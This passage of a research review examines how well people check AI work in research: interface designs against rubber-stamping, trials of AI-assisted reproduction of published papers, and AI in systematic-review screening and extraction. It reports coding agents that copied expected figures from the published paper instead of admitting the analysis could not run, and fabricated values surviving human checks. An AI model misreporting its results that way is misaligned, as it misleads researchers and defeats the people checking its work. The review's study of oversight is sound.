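An AI can also give evidence without recommending an answer, so the user has no single answer to approve. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) gives the example of a system that narrows the diagnosis of a skin lesion down to several possibilities and shows the evidence for and against each.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested the idea with 375 people in Germany. Each participant estimated how likely it was that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. The Brier score in the table below is the average squared difference between the estimate and the truth, so lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

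| Help from the AI | Brier score | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The groups' scores did not differ significantly, but all three groups with evidence took significantly longer than people with no help. When participants had to ask for the evidence, only 63% opened it every time. Kornowicz also describes an experiment that Le and colleagues published earlier in 2024, which found the opposite. Their participants judged house prices better, and took no longer, when they saw evidence for several options without a recommendation.

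Participants in Kornowicz's experiment were given evidence they couldn't check. They could see, for example, how much a university degree had raised the AI's estimate, but not whether the estimate was right. In a systematic review, the agent could give the reviewer something to check by showing both rows of the results table, with a note on how each compares with the protocol, and leaving the reviewer to choose. The reviewer would then have to read the row labels, although they might still pick whichever row came first.

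### Asking for more than a click

If approving takes one click and objecting takes two minutes of typing, a busy reviewer has a reason to approve. Beck and colleagues tested a version of this by requiring half of their participants to enter the correct figure whenever they said one was wrong. Those participants objected less often than the others. They missed more errors but also overturned fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), though the difference disappeared in a regression that accounted for participants' characteristics.

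The extra work seems mostly to have made people less ready to object, which helps only if the AI is very accurate. It is still worth asking for a correction, because the review needs the right number, but the interface can make correcting quick. If the reviewer has to click the supporting row to either confirm or correct an entry, both choices take about the same effort. Beck and colleagues didn't test this design.

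Requiring an edit before approval is more drastic. It might make someone read a draft paragraph closely, since most paragraphs can be improved. It makes no sense for a table of extracted numbers, because changing a correct figure creates an error.

Reviewers would still miss some errors under all of these arrangements because they lack the knowledge to recognize them. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. Catching the 0.62 also requires that kind of understanding.

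### Planting errors to test attention

Planting known errors among the agent's results measures reviewers' attention but may not improve it. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who started with three wrong figures were no more careful afterward. Telling reviewers which errors they missed might work better.

The measurement is also rough unless the team plants many errors. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, their estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78%. At two minutes a check, those 20 errors take the reviewer 40 minutes. The software must also keep a list of the planted errors and restore the true values before pooling, or a planted error could end up in the published review.

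### What people will put up with

Participants in *To Trust or to Think* rated the forcing designs as more complex than ordinary explanations (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). People tended to like and trust the system more when they did worse on questions the AI got wrong, so designers who went by ratings alone might have rejected the forcing designs. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that users tend to abandon demanding systems in routine work, while professionals in high-stakes fields may be more willing to use them. Data extraction is hard to classify because it is routine work that can have serious consequences.

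A 30-second wait before each of 400 figures also adds up to more than three hours. A team could save its more demanding checks for figures that would change the conclusion if wrong, and tell reviewers why the software slows them down there.

### When experts overturn correct answers

People can also trust an AI too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to distrust an algorithm's advice and prefer a human's judgment. Beck and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people became more averse to an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperformed people overall. That study didn't concern scholarly work, but the reviewer who finds 0.62 could react the same way and start changing correct figures in other trials.

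Lack of knowledge can have the same effect. One of the figures in Beck and colleagues' experiment was correct, but participants had to understand two ways of accounting for emissions to recognize this, and only 21% judged it correctly. Asking the others to think harder might not have helped, because participants who spent longer on the task missed fewer errors but overturned more correct figures.

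Suppose an agent gets 380 of 400 figures right and a reviewer changes 30 of them. If the reviewer picked the 30 at random, only one or two would have been wrong to begin with. To improve the review, the reviewer has to be much better than chance at finding the errors.

Experiments outside scholarship suggest that people often aren't good enough at overriding AI. In a study by He and colleagues, for example, some participants spoiled an agent's correct plan for setting an alarm. Kornowicz cites research in which an AI did up to 15.5 percentage points better than unaided people, yet people with its help didn't necessarily improve. One possible reason is aversion to AI advice. In Kornowicz's own experiment, though, people who saw only the AI's recommendation and could depart from it scored about as well as the AI alone (0.173 against 0.178), so their changes did no visible harm.

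In Beck and colleagues' study, participants who disliked AI overturned more correct figures but were more accurate overall because they missed fewer errors. Their suspicion helped because four of the seven scored figures were wrong. The same people might do worse than trusting reviewers if the AI were right 95% of the time.

A team can find out which problem it has by asking a second person to check samples of the approvals and the overrides. For each override, the software could show both figures and the results table without identifying the AI's figure. The second person would then have to use the row labels and the protocol to choose between 0.62 and 0.84, without being swayed by trust or distrust of the AI.

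## Do experts with AI check published research better than experts without it?

Suppose the lung cancer team never spots the misread 0.62 and publishes its review, together with the data file and the pooling script. Another researcher could check the published result in three ways:

| Check | Question | Answer for this review |
|---|---|---|
| Computational reproduction | Does the authors' code, run on the authors' data, give the published numbers? | Yes, it gives 0.86 again |
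| Search for coding errors | Do the code and data match what the paper describes? | No, but the researcher has to compare the data file with the trial report to find out |
| Robustness checks | Does the result survive other reasonable choices? | No, because leaving out this one trial moves the ratio to 0.95 |

All three use the original data. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (Kubota, Yakura and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such checks from collecting new data, for example in another trial of the drug.

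### A trial with 103 teams

The best evidence on whether AI helps experts with these checks comes from the randomized trial reported in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. Between February and November 2024, Brodeur and colleagues held seven one-day events for 288 researchers, from master's students to professors. They put the researchers into teams at random, then assigned each team to one of three arms:

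- 33 human-only teams could not use any AI.
- 35 AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as much or as little as they liked.
- 35 AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT. They were not supposed to read the paper, the code or the data, and could run only code that ChatGPT gave them.

ChatGPT ran mainly on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Each team received a paper from a leading social science journal, along with the authors' code and data. It had seven hours to reproduce a few chosen results, look for coding errors, and propose and run up to two robustness checks. The organizers had already reproduced the chosen results and knew of coding errors that they had not made public.

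| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |
| Ran two good robustness checks | 79% | 80% | 46% |

A major error was one that could affect the paper's claims, such as a mistake in the main variable. A good robustness check had to be clear, feasible, new and relevant to whether the paper's method was credible.

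The human-only and AI-assisted teams differed significantly only in the number of major errors they found. The 33 human-only teams found 56 and the 35 AI-assisted teams found 26. The gap was about one error per team (95% interval 0.3 to 1.7) after adjusting for the event, the software and the teams' makeup. So the trial found no convincing complementarity on any of these measures.

The AI had little room to improve reproduction, because human-only teams succeeded 94% of the time. The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points in favor of the human-only teams, with an interval from 14 points in their favor to 11 against. Because the organizers knew that every chosen result reproduced, this part of the trial tested whether teams could get the code to run, not whether they would notice a result that does not reproduce.

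The 37% figure is weak evidence of what AI can do alone today. People in the AI-led arm moved files and error messages to and from a chat window by hand, and in focus groups they described made-up reasoning and long debugging loops. Brodeur and colleagues call the figure a lower bound for a better-designed autonomous system. They add that this level of performance may already have been useful where nobody would otherwise check a paper, since reproducing one study costs about $365 on average at ten leading economics journals.

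### Why did the AI-assisted teams find fewer major errors?

Lack of time probably wasn't the reason. Both groups typically finished the reproduction in about an hour and a half, which left them more than five hours to look for errors.

One possible explanation is that teams relied too much on ChatGPT, asking it whether the code was sound and moving on after getting a reassuring answer. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that strong coders may also have tried harder in human-only teams, while people with ChatGPT may have felt less responsible for the outcome. Or ChatGPT may have made people less ready to object. That would fit with the AI-assisted teams also reporting 0.36 fewer false errors per team, but this difference was not significant (the interval runs from 0.97 fewer to 0.26 more).

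The two groups found almost the same number of errors in data preparation, but the AI-assisted teams found about 0.6 fewer per team in the regression analysis (*p* = 0.07). In one example of a regression error, the paper describes one set of control variables and the code uses another. To find such an error, someone has to compare the paper with the code. People who let ChatGPT summarize one or the other may do less of this, which could explain the difference, though the trial didn't measure how much of either they read.

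Human-only teams working in Stata, a statistics program, found significantly more major errors than all the other groups. ChatGPT could run Python but not Stata, so it probably helped less with those papers. That would explain why the AI-assisted teams gained nothing from AI, but not why they did worse than teams without it.

All teams with ChatGPT had to hand in their conversations. Teams that sent fewer prompts than the median found fewer major and minor errors and were less likely to reproduce the results, the opposite of what we would expect if heavy use had caused the problem. None of these differences was significant at the 5% level, and more persistent teams may both send more prompts and find more errors. Teams with less experience of AI tended to send more prompts, but this was not significant either. The AI-assisted and AI-led teams' prompts had little wording in common.

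Counting prompts can't show whether a team pasted in a faulty line, was told it was fine and believed it. The transcripts are public, so other researchers could look for such cases and estimate how much of the gap they explain.

The participants' own accounts don't settle the question. In April 2025, Brodeur and colleagues held focus groups with 25 of them, who already knew the main results. People from AI-assisted teams said ChatGPT sped up their work, but their teams were no faster on average. They also said they gave it small jobs, such as locating files, and kept control of the conceptual work. If so, it's hard to explain why they missed so many major errors.

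Chance may have contributed too. The number of major errors found varied widely among human-only teams (a standard deviation of 2.6 around the average of 1.7), so a few very successful teams probably account for much of the gap. Without adjustment, the difference was only just significant (*p* = 0.049). The gap is also less clear for errors that were already known. The adjusted results imply that human-only teams missed about 78% of these, AI-assisted teams 82% and AI-led teams 93%. The difference between human-only and AI-assisted teams was not significant.

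Access to ChatGPT in 2024 didn't help experts find errors, and may well have made them worse at it. The 78% figure is perhaps more worrying, because it means that a team of researchers working without AI for a whole day still missed most of the known errors.

### Faster reproduction with a 2026 agent

The AI agents of 2026 open the files, install the software and run the code themselves. In June 2026, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues reported a small randomized study of how using them affects attempts to reproduce published results, in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. They chose 20 papers in machine learning and social science and one result to reproduce from each. Five evaluators attempted ten papers each, half by hand and half with GPT-5.4 running in OpenAI's Codex, for 50 attempts in all. Each attempt was limited to three hours, and evaluators working by hand could search the web but not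 use generative AI.

Working by hand took 2.11 times as long as working with the agent. The true gap is probably larger, because five of the 25 manual attempts ran into the time limit and none of the assisted ones did. In 19 of the 25 assisted attempts, the agent did all the work once the evaluator had started it. In one of the other six, it made at least one major error and needed redirecting. In another, it wasted a lot of time on the wrong approach, then stopped, as its instructions required, and proposed a different one. The evaluator approved the new approach, and it worked.

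The agent left 2 of the 114 problems it ran into completely unresolved, whereas people working by hand left 11 of 60. Evaluators thought the agent was most useful for setting up the software and running the code.

The study can't show that people with an agent make better decisions, because nobody had established the right answer for each paper. If the agent reached the published number by a flawed method, the attempt would look like a quick success, and the evaluators weren't asked to look for coding errors. Because the agent completed 19 of 25 attempts alone, the study mostly measures automation and provides little evidence about oversight. Nadgir and colleagues did include two papers that earlier reproducers had been unable to reproduce perfectly, without telling the evaluators. Two such papers are too few to test the evaluators' judgment, though a larger set would make a good test.

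The five evaluators were among the study's authors. They knew when they had the agent and may have worked more slowly without it, even if unintentionally. Nadgir and colleagues acknowledge this and have published the terminal logs. This bias could explain some of the twofold difference, but probably not all of it. The researchers also point out that people who reproduce a paper by hand come to understand its code and data. Someone who relied on the agent would lack that knowledge when judging whether the code is right.

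### How well agents reproduce papers alone

Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave two agents 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication, with no human help:

| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks correct | 93% | 62% |
| Papers with every task correct | 78% | 36% |
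| Tasks where the agent couldn't get the code to work | 0% | 18% |

Nadgir and colleagues report that the best agent of 2024 scored 19% on the hardest level of CORE-Bench, a set of reproduction tasks from several fields. Their best agent scored 100% on a corrected version of that level.

An agent's score on one set of papers may not carry over to another. GPT-5.3-Codex got 62% of Alizadeh and colleagues' tasks right, but 97% on the corrected CORE-Bench. Many of its failures in the first study came from missing software packages and file paths that worked only on the original author's computer. A journal that wants to use an agent should therefore try it first on papers whose results its staff have already reproduced.

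Alizadeh and colleagues also included ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. Both agents recognized all ten in every run. But when the researchers added the published paper to the files, Claude Code gave a wrong answer in 11 of 30 attempts at these tasks and Codex in 3 of 30. The agents tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that the analysis couldn't run. An editor who only compared the agent's number with the published one would see a match, but the record of tool calls would show that no script had produced the number.

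An easy precaution is to withhold the paper's results until the agent has produced its own. Kubota and colleagues' prototype instead writes new code from the paper's description of its methods, then revises that code until a language model scores the match with the published table at 95 or more out of 100, or until it runs out of attempts. This can help with older papers published without their code. But a system that keeps changing its analysis until it gets the published answer may get there through choices the authors never made. Its reports on the mismatches may be more informative than the final match. Alizadeh and colleagues found that even subtle wording in the instructions can push agents to search for an analysis that confirms the published result.

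An agent's stated confidence is no help in deciding which reproductions to check. Nadgir and colleagues asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, how confident they were after each run. The models succeeded 93% of the time but gave an average confidence of 32%. Their confidence fell as more of their commands failed, although failed commands had no relation to whether the final answer was right. None of the five models' confidence ratings seemed to distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than chance. The agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested on programming tasks were instead far too confident. A rule that stops for a person whenever confidence is low would have constantly interrupted good runs in the first study and let too many failed runs through in the second.

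The agent's actions are a better guide. In Nadgir and colleagues' benchmark, agents succeeded in 95% of runs when they diagnosed and repaired a fault in the original authors' code, but in only 68% when they gave up on that code and wrote their own. An interface could show every line the agent changed and list the rewritten analyses first.

Nadgir and colleagues classified 56 failures, and the largest group, 18, came from computing or reporting the wrong quantity. In one run, GPT-5.4 correctly calculated four measures of how well a method predicts drug sensitivity, then reported the wrong one.

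### When the code runs but does the wrong thing

A result can reproduce perfectly even if the analysis behind it is wrong. The Institute for Replication led the audit that Torres mentioned, *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026). It covers 79 economics articles and 31 political science articles from 12 journals that require authors to share their data and code. Most results reproduced, but 26 of the 110 articles had coding errors.

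The worst errors included large numbers of duplicated observations, a main treatment variable with the wrong labels, and statistical models that differed from the ones in the article. Not all of the errors affected the conclusions. The count of 26 is probably too low. Only about 30% of the articles came with both the raw data and the code that cleaned it, so cleaning mistakes were often impossible to see. The reproducers spent an average of 13 working days on each article, far longer than the teams in the 2024 trial, but could still have missed some errors.

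Many of these errors produce no error message. *AI is writing more research code* (Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones, 2026), a World Bank article from November, describes a Stata command that joins two tables using an identifier that isn't unique in either. The command runs, but it can match the wrong records. The article also cites a benchmark of econometric tasks in which agents got 79% right at first and 97% once they could run and revise their own code. In every remaining failure, the code ran but returned a wrong number.

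Agents can search for such problems, but an expert then needs to review their findings. Singh and colleagues built reusable instructions that have an agent read a project's code and documentation and apply more than 60 checks. The agent may not run or change anything at this stage. It reports each finding's location and severity, and whether it could make the repair itself. With the researcher's approval, it can then fix mechanical faults, but it leaves analytical choices, such as which people belong in the sample, to the researcher. In a test on a small invented project, the agent found all three planted errors. This is promising, but the test can't show how many errors the agent would miss in a real project or how many false alarms it would raise.

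False alarms matter a lot when AI checks thousands of articles. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, September 2026) reports the results of running an automated workflow on 4,452 articles from five leading economics journals. (Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic.) The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices. A discrepancy might be a serious mistake or a rounding difference in an appendix table. If an expert took one hour to judge each flagged article, the work would take about two years full-time.

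Robustness checks raise the same difficulty. The workflow tested 1,908 articles by removing single units of data, and in 963 of them this changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. But an article may report dozens of estimates, and one close to zero can easily double without affecting any conclusion. In the Institute for Replication's audit, people chose the alternative analyses themselves, and 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction. Researchers with more coding experience found lower rates of robustness, probably because they were better at spotting the choices a result depended on.

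When software runs the analysis, as HLER's fixed scripts do, the expert's main job is to judge whether the code does what the paper says. An agent can show each sentence of the methods section beside the code that implements it, which would help experts catch regression errors like those the AI-assisted teams missed in 2024. No experiment has yet tested whether experts find more errors when a late-2026 agent does this.

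When the agent finds a mismatch, someone still has to decide which side is wrong. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, the analysis should group its standard errors by village according to a comment in the code, but the code doesn't do so. If a grant program gave money to whole villages, the code is wrong and the published result looks more certain than it is. If the program chose individual households by lottery, the code may be fine and the comment out of date. The expert has to know how the program gave out the grants, which the code may not record.

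## Does human checking of AI make systematic reviews more accurate?

Someone who reruns the published lung cancer analysis might eventually find the misread 0.62, but a review team would rather catch it before publication. Systematic reviewers already have a safeguard for this, which they use for three kinds of decision:

- Screening: does this trial belong in the review, judging first by its title and abstract and then by the full text?
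- Data extraction: which patients, treatments and results does the trial report?
- Risk of bias: could flaws in how the researchers ran the trial have distorted its result?

Some errors get through even when two people answer each question separately and then settle their differences. *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2025) cites earlier studies that found error rates of 34–36% when one person extracts the data alone, 16–24% when a second person checks the work, and 14–16% when two people extract the data independently.

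A team can fit an AI into this arrangement in several ways:

| Role of the AI | What people still do | How an error gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Second reviewer | One person works separately, and people settle the differences | The person and the AI make the same mistake |
| Author of a first draft | One person checks each entry against the paper | The person accepts a wrong entry |
| Sole judge where models agree | People decide only the conflicts | The models agree on a wrong answer |

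The largest study of human-checked AI data extraction found it slightly more accurate than extraction by people alone. But the study used models from 2023 and 2024, and its main comparison doesn't show whether the human check improved the AI's drafts. Most other studies score the AI's answers before anyone has checked them, so they measure how many errors the AI makes but not how many a reviewer would catch.

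### Extraction with a human check

In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of extracting data in six ongoing systematic reviews, covering 63 studies and 9,341 data items. In one, Claude (versions 2.1, 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet) extracted the data and a person verified it. In the other, people did all the work. Where the results differed, adjudicators checked the published papers without knowing which process had produced which answer.

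| | AI draft, checked by a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct items | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Misallocated data | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Incorrect calculations | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

The assisted process got about 187 more items right than the human one. The 95% intervals for the two accuracies don't overlap, but they are probably too narrow because they treat every item as independent, and many items came from the same paper. It seems safe to conclude that the assisted process was about as accurate as the human one and usually faster, although in a review of nerve blocks it took 85 minutes per study, against 60 for the human process.

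Human checking can miss fabricated data. Roughly 75 fabricated items remained in the assisted process after a person had verified Claude's work. People working without AI also recorded about 47 values that the adjudicators classed as fabricated. Misallocated data, the category closest to the misread hazard ratio, were about equally common in both processes.

This comparison can't show how much the checking contributed. The result would have been the same if Claude had been right 91% of the time and the reviewers had approved everything. In an earlier test that Gartlehner describes, Claude alone got 154 of 160 items (96.3%) right in ten trial reports. Those items may have been easier, but that accuracy is a reason not to assume that the unchecked drafts were less than 91% accurate.

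A smaller trial had less chance of finding a difference in accuracy. In *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues (2026) asked five experienced reviewers in Japan to work on four mpox papers each. The software randomly assigned them to work with or without a summary by OpenAI's o3. Reviewers averaged 27.5 minutes with the summary and 34.5 without. After adjusting for the reviewer and the paper, the saving was 7.9 minutes, but this was not statistically significant (95% interval from 17.3 minutes faster to 1.5 minutes slower).

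Accuracy was 100% in both conditions, but there were only 9 assisted tasks and 11 unassisted ones. Nine correct out of nine is compatible with a true error rate as high as 34%. One specialist, who didn't know which tasks were assisted, judged whether the answers conveyed the intended meaning of each paper. That is a much looser test than comparing a hazard ratio with a results table. The software also gave o3 only the first 10,000 characters of each paper, which is probably less than half of an average one. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether a reviewer would catch an error in a table near the end.

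Sercombe, Bryant and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, found that a person needed 36 minutes to extract data from a study by hand, whereas ChatGPT needed 27 seconds and a person then needed 13 minutes to review its output. But they measured accuracy only before that review, so we don't know how many errors remained afterwards. The unreviewed output matched the human extraction in about 90% of fields overall and 77.5% of fields for statistical results. In 18 fields across the 20 studies, ChatGPT was right and the human extractor was wrong.

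*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), a protocol posted in June, describes a larger comparison with a newer model. One team will extract data from 100 pediatric trials by hand and have a second person verify them. Another team will do the same with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in place of the first person. An adjudicator who doesn't know which method each team used will consult the papers only where the teams differ, so if both teams take the same number from the wrong row, the study won't count it as an error. Checking a random sample of the agreed items would fix this with little extra work.

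### What the AI gets wrong before anyone checks

Studies of unchecked output are still useful because they show reviewers what to look for. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and Elicit, an AI research tool, in July 2024. Each tool extracted three kinds of information from 30 articles, and the researchers compared the results with data two people had extracted independently. Elicit found everything relevant in 80 of 90 extractions and GPT-4o in 76.

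The tools returned incorrect data in seven of the 180 extractions, and five of these contained values that appeared nowhere in the article. Others had a real number with the wrong label, or the right type of calculation with the wrong inputs. Requiring a source passage for each value should expose the invented numbers but not the mislabeled ones.

Sercombe and colleagues found that ChatGPT's most frequent mistake was to write "not specified" when the paper contained the information. When it inserted something wrong, it had usually taken it from another part of the paper, for example by giving the number of participants at the start of a study as the number at follow-up. A reviewer who only follows the links beside completed fields will miss the omissions, because confirming "not specified" requires searching the paper.

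Errors can also cluster in certain fields. According to *AI-driven evidence synthesis*, Claude got 98 of 1,873 items wrong in a set of randomized trials, and 79 of those errors concerned numbers of participants. A reviewer who rechecked only those fields could have caught four fifths of the errors. But a team would first have to find the pattern for its own model and topic. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* (Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues, 2026), which covers the economic burden of pancreatic cancer, reports that the AI's extractions were 73% accurate on average and contained no invented data. The AI got 25% of extractions wrong for costs and 9% for patient characteristics.

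How a team defines the fields it wants extracted may matter more than which model it uses. *EviStreams* reports that, across four sets of clinical papers and three families of leading models, extraction quality depended far more on the field definitions than on the model. For example, "Hazard ratio for death, all patients as randomized" is a better definition than "hazard ratio". A specific definition also helps the reviewer, who otherwise has to guess what counts as a correct entry.

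### Two ways to screen with AI suggestions

Screening produces far more decisions than extraction, so teams have a stronger reason to let the AI make some of them. In *AISysRev* (Huotala, Kuutila and colleagues, 2026), a free screening tool, the user enters the inclusion and exclusion criteria and one or more language models judge each title and abstract. The tool then offers two views:

- In the paper view, a person judges every paper individually, with the models' suggestions beside it. Each model gives a yes or no, a score on a seven-point scale, and a probability that the paper belongs.
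- In the list view, the tool averages the models' probabilities and puts the likeliest papers first. A person can work down the list and stop, for example after excluding ten papers in a row.

A team that uses the paper view looks at everything, but its reviewers see the models' answers before giving their own, so they may repeat the models' mistakes. The tool also lets reviewers screen without suggestions, which keeps their judgment separate from the models' answers.

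The list view saves more time, but reviewers can miss relevant papers below the point where they stop. If 3% of the papers at that point in the list are relevant, the next ten will all be irrelevant about 74% of the time. Huotala and colleagues suggest this view for rapid reviews, which trade some completeness for speed.

In a trial of the screening tool AISysRev on 137 papers about time pressure in software engineering, two experts found that models handled 113 of the papers easily. The other 24 were borderline, and included 7 of the 13 relevant papers. One borderline paper, about hackathons, mentioned time pressure only in a vague sentence about its findings. The experts kept it for full reading, but the models often excluded papers like this. A team could therefore save a lot of work by letting the AI handle the obvious cases, but it would have to identify the borderline ones reliably.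 Huotala and colleagues haven't yet tested whether people screen more accurately with the tool than without it.

### AI as the second screener

Wang-Silvanto and colleagues studied a review in which an AI replaced one of two human screeners. A person and a machine learning tool from Nested Knowledge, a company that sells review software, each judged 1,307 abstracts, and people settled the conflicts. The researchers compared the result with a separate team's conventional review of the same question.

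The AI found between 82% and 87% of the relevant abstracts. Together, the AI and the human screeners selected 85 abstracts for full reading, compared with 89 in the conventional review. The researchers attribute the difference to four eligible abstracts that the AI didn't include. But the human screeners made the final decisions, so they probably either missed these too or changed their minds when they settled the conflicts.

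Human screening recovered most of what the AI missed. The study can't show whether a person and the AI together were more accurate than two people, because it treated the conventional review as correct.

Evidence from older classifiers, which learn from papers people have already sorted, is less favorable. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hida, Ribeiro and Yahata, 2026) cites an experiment by Costalonga and colleagues in which pairs of people came significantly closer to the final selection than pairs of one person and a classifier. Language models may do better than these classifiers, but the experiment suggests that not every second opinion is as useful as a second person's.

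AI can also help reviewers correct their own mistakes. Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, examined 108 disagreements between people and small models such as GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, across six software engineering reviews with just over 1,000 papers. They attributed five of these to human error, although the evidence for one was inconclusive. In one case, two reviewers had each missed a paper mainly about time pressure in a software team, which both models had included. The reviewers changed their decision after reading the models' reasons.

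Even five corrections can matter, because a missed study can change a review's conclusion. The models' reasons could also mislead people, and a persuasive reason to exclude a relevant paper would do the most harm. A team can reduce this risk by using the AI only to flag exclusions for rechecking, after people have made their own decisions.

### Sending only the conflicts to people

Hida and colleagues propose having an AI model judge each paper several times. If the verdicts all agree, the software accepts them without a person, except for a sample that people check. If the verdicts conflict, a person decides. Hida and colleagues haven't tested this procedure, but they based it on an experiment in which 12 models judged 518 papers five times each.

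Many of the models gave different answers for the same paper on different runs, even with the setting meant to make them most consistent. The procedure would send those papers to a person. But a model can also be consistently wrong. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, had perfect agreement across all five runs, yet it classified only about 75% of the papers correctly in one review and 67% in the other. Excluding every paper in the second review would have been 68% accurate. A rule that accepted unanimous answers would have accepted nearly all of the model's answers, including about 130 wrong ones in the second review.

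Using different models helps because one may detect what another misses. In Mäntylä and colleagues' study, one model classified research at Volvo Trucks as outside the software industry. The researchers disagreed, and the difference between the models' answers helped them see that their criterion was vague.

The rule for combining the models' answers also affects which papers a review includes. In a set of 445 papers from the same study, a person selected 33. Including every paper that either of two models selected would have kept 228. The team switched to including only papers that all three of its models selected, which left 43. The stricter rule saved a lot of reading, but it would also lose any relevant paper that even one model excluded. The researchers chose it for a rapid review of the most notable studies, after seeing that Gemini included far too many papers.

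### When the models agree and are wrong

If two models made mistakes independently, they would rarely both be wrong about the same item. In practice, they often are. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro separately extract 384 fields from eight studies of knee surgery:

| Result | Fields |
|---|---|
| Both fully correct | 315 |
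| Both incomplete | 28 |
| Both wrong | 15 |
| One better than the other | 26 |

GPT-5.2 was wrong in 25 fields, Gemini in 21, and both in 15. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in only one or two fields. In the detailed results, at least one model was fully correct in 88% of fields, although the paper's summary gives 95%.

Conflicts between the models would therefore reveal only some of the problems. At least one model fell short in 69 fields, and one did better than the other in only 26 of these. The models could have given different wrong answers in some of the other 43, which software would detect. But Vivekanantha and colleagues report that the two models gave the same answer in 342 fields, all of them correct or incomplete, so they gave the same incomplete answer in at least 27.

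Two models can make the same error because the material is hard. In Helms Andersen and colleagues' test, Elicit and GPT-4o were both wrong on four of the 90 extractions, and all four involved tables. Models also learn from much of the same text, so they can share a misunderstanding. One review in Mäntylä and colleagues' study covered papers about using AI to test software, and its criteria explicitly excluded papers about testing AI. Two models from different companies still included several of those papers.

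Sometimes both models are right and the reference answer is wrong. In the knee surgery study, two medical students produced the reference data and a resident checked their work. When two models agree with each other but not with such a reference, someone should reread the paper before counting an error. A person and an AI can also agree on a wrong answer, just as two models can.

A team can measure shared errors by checking a random sample of the matching answers. In extraction, a modest sample is enough to reveal a common problem. About 8% of the matching answers in the knee surgery data were incomplete, so a sample of 50 would have a 98% chance of including at least one of these.

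Screening needs much larger samples because relevant papers are rare. Suppose the models agree on excluding 4,520 records, and a person rereads 300 of them at random and finds nothing relevant. At the usual 95% confidence level, there could still be as many as 43 or so relevant papers among the 4,520. To be similarly confident that no more than five remain, the person would have to read about 1,800 records and find nothing. That still saves more than half of the reading.

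The team is more likely to find errors if it also checks the agreed exclusions with the highest predicted probability of inclusion. It should keep these records separate from the random sample, because only the random sample gives an unbiased error rate. The checker should not see the models' decisions. If the sample reveals a misunderstanding, such as the one about testing AI, the team has to rewrite the criterion and screen all affected records again.

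### Risk of bias

A risk-of-bias judgment is harder to check than an extracted number. Suppose the lung cancer trial was open-label, meaning that patients and doctors knew who received the drug. This matters little when the result is the number of deaths, but it could matter a lot if doctors had to judge from a scan whether a tumor had grown. A sentence in the paper describing the trial as open-label is good evidence that it was, but the reviewer still has to decide whether that could have biased a particular result.

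RobotReviewer, a machine learning system that predates current language models, showed reviewers its judgments alongside supporting sentences from the trial report, and let them edit both. In a randomized study published in 2019, reviewers accepted most of its judgments. In another, published in 2022, reviewers who used it were about as accurate as those who didn't.

These trials are now mainly of historical interest, but they measured what people concluded with the system's help, which many later studies of language models haven't done. *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment* discusses a study whose authors concluded that Claude could not yet replace human assessors. The commentary suggests using Claude for a first pass instead, to flag trials or types of bias that need an expert's attention. It also recommends that the researchers simulate a process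 in which Claude makes one of two independent assessments and people resolve the differences.

A simulation like this could show how many judgments would need discussion, but not whether people would resolve them correctly or whether a confident explanation from Claude would sway them. To test that, researchers would need to repeat the RobotReviewer trials with a current model and compare the assisted judgments with both the model's own and those of unassisted people.

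### What Cochrane and its partners require

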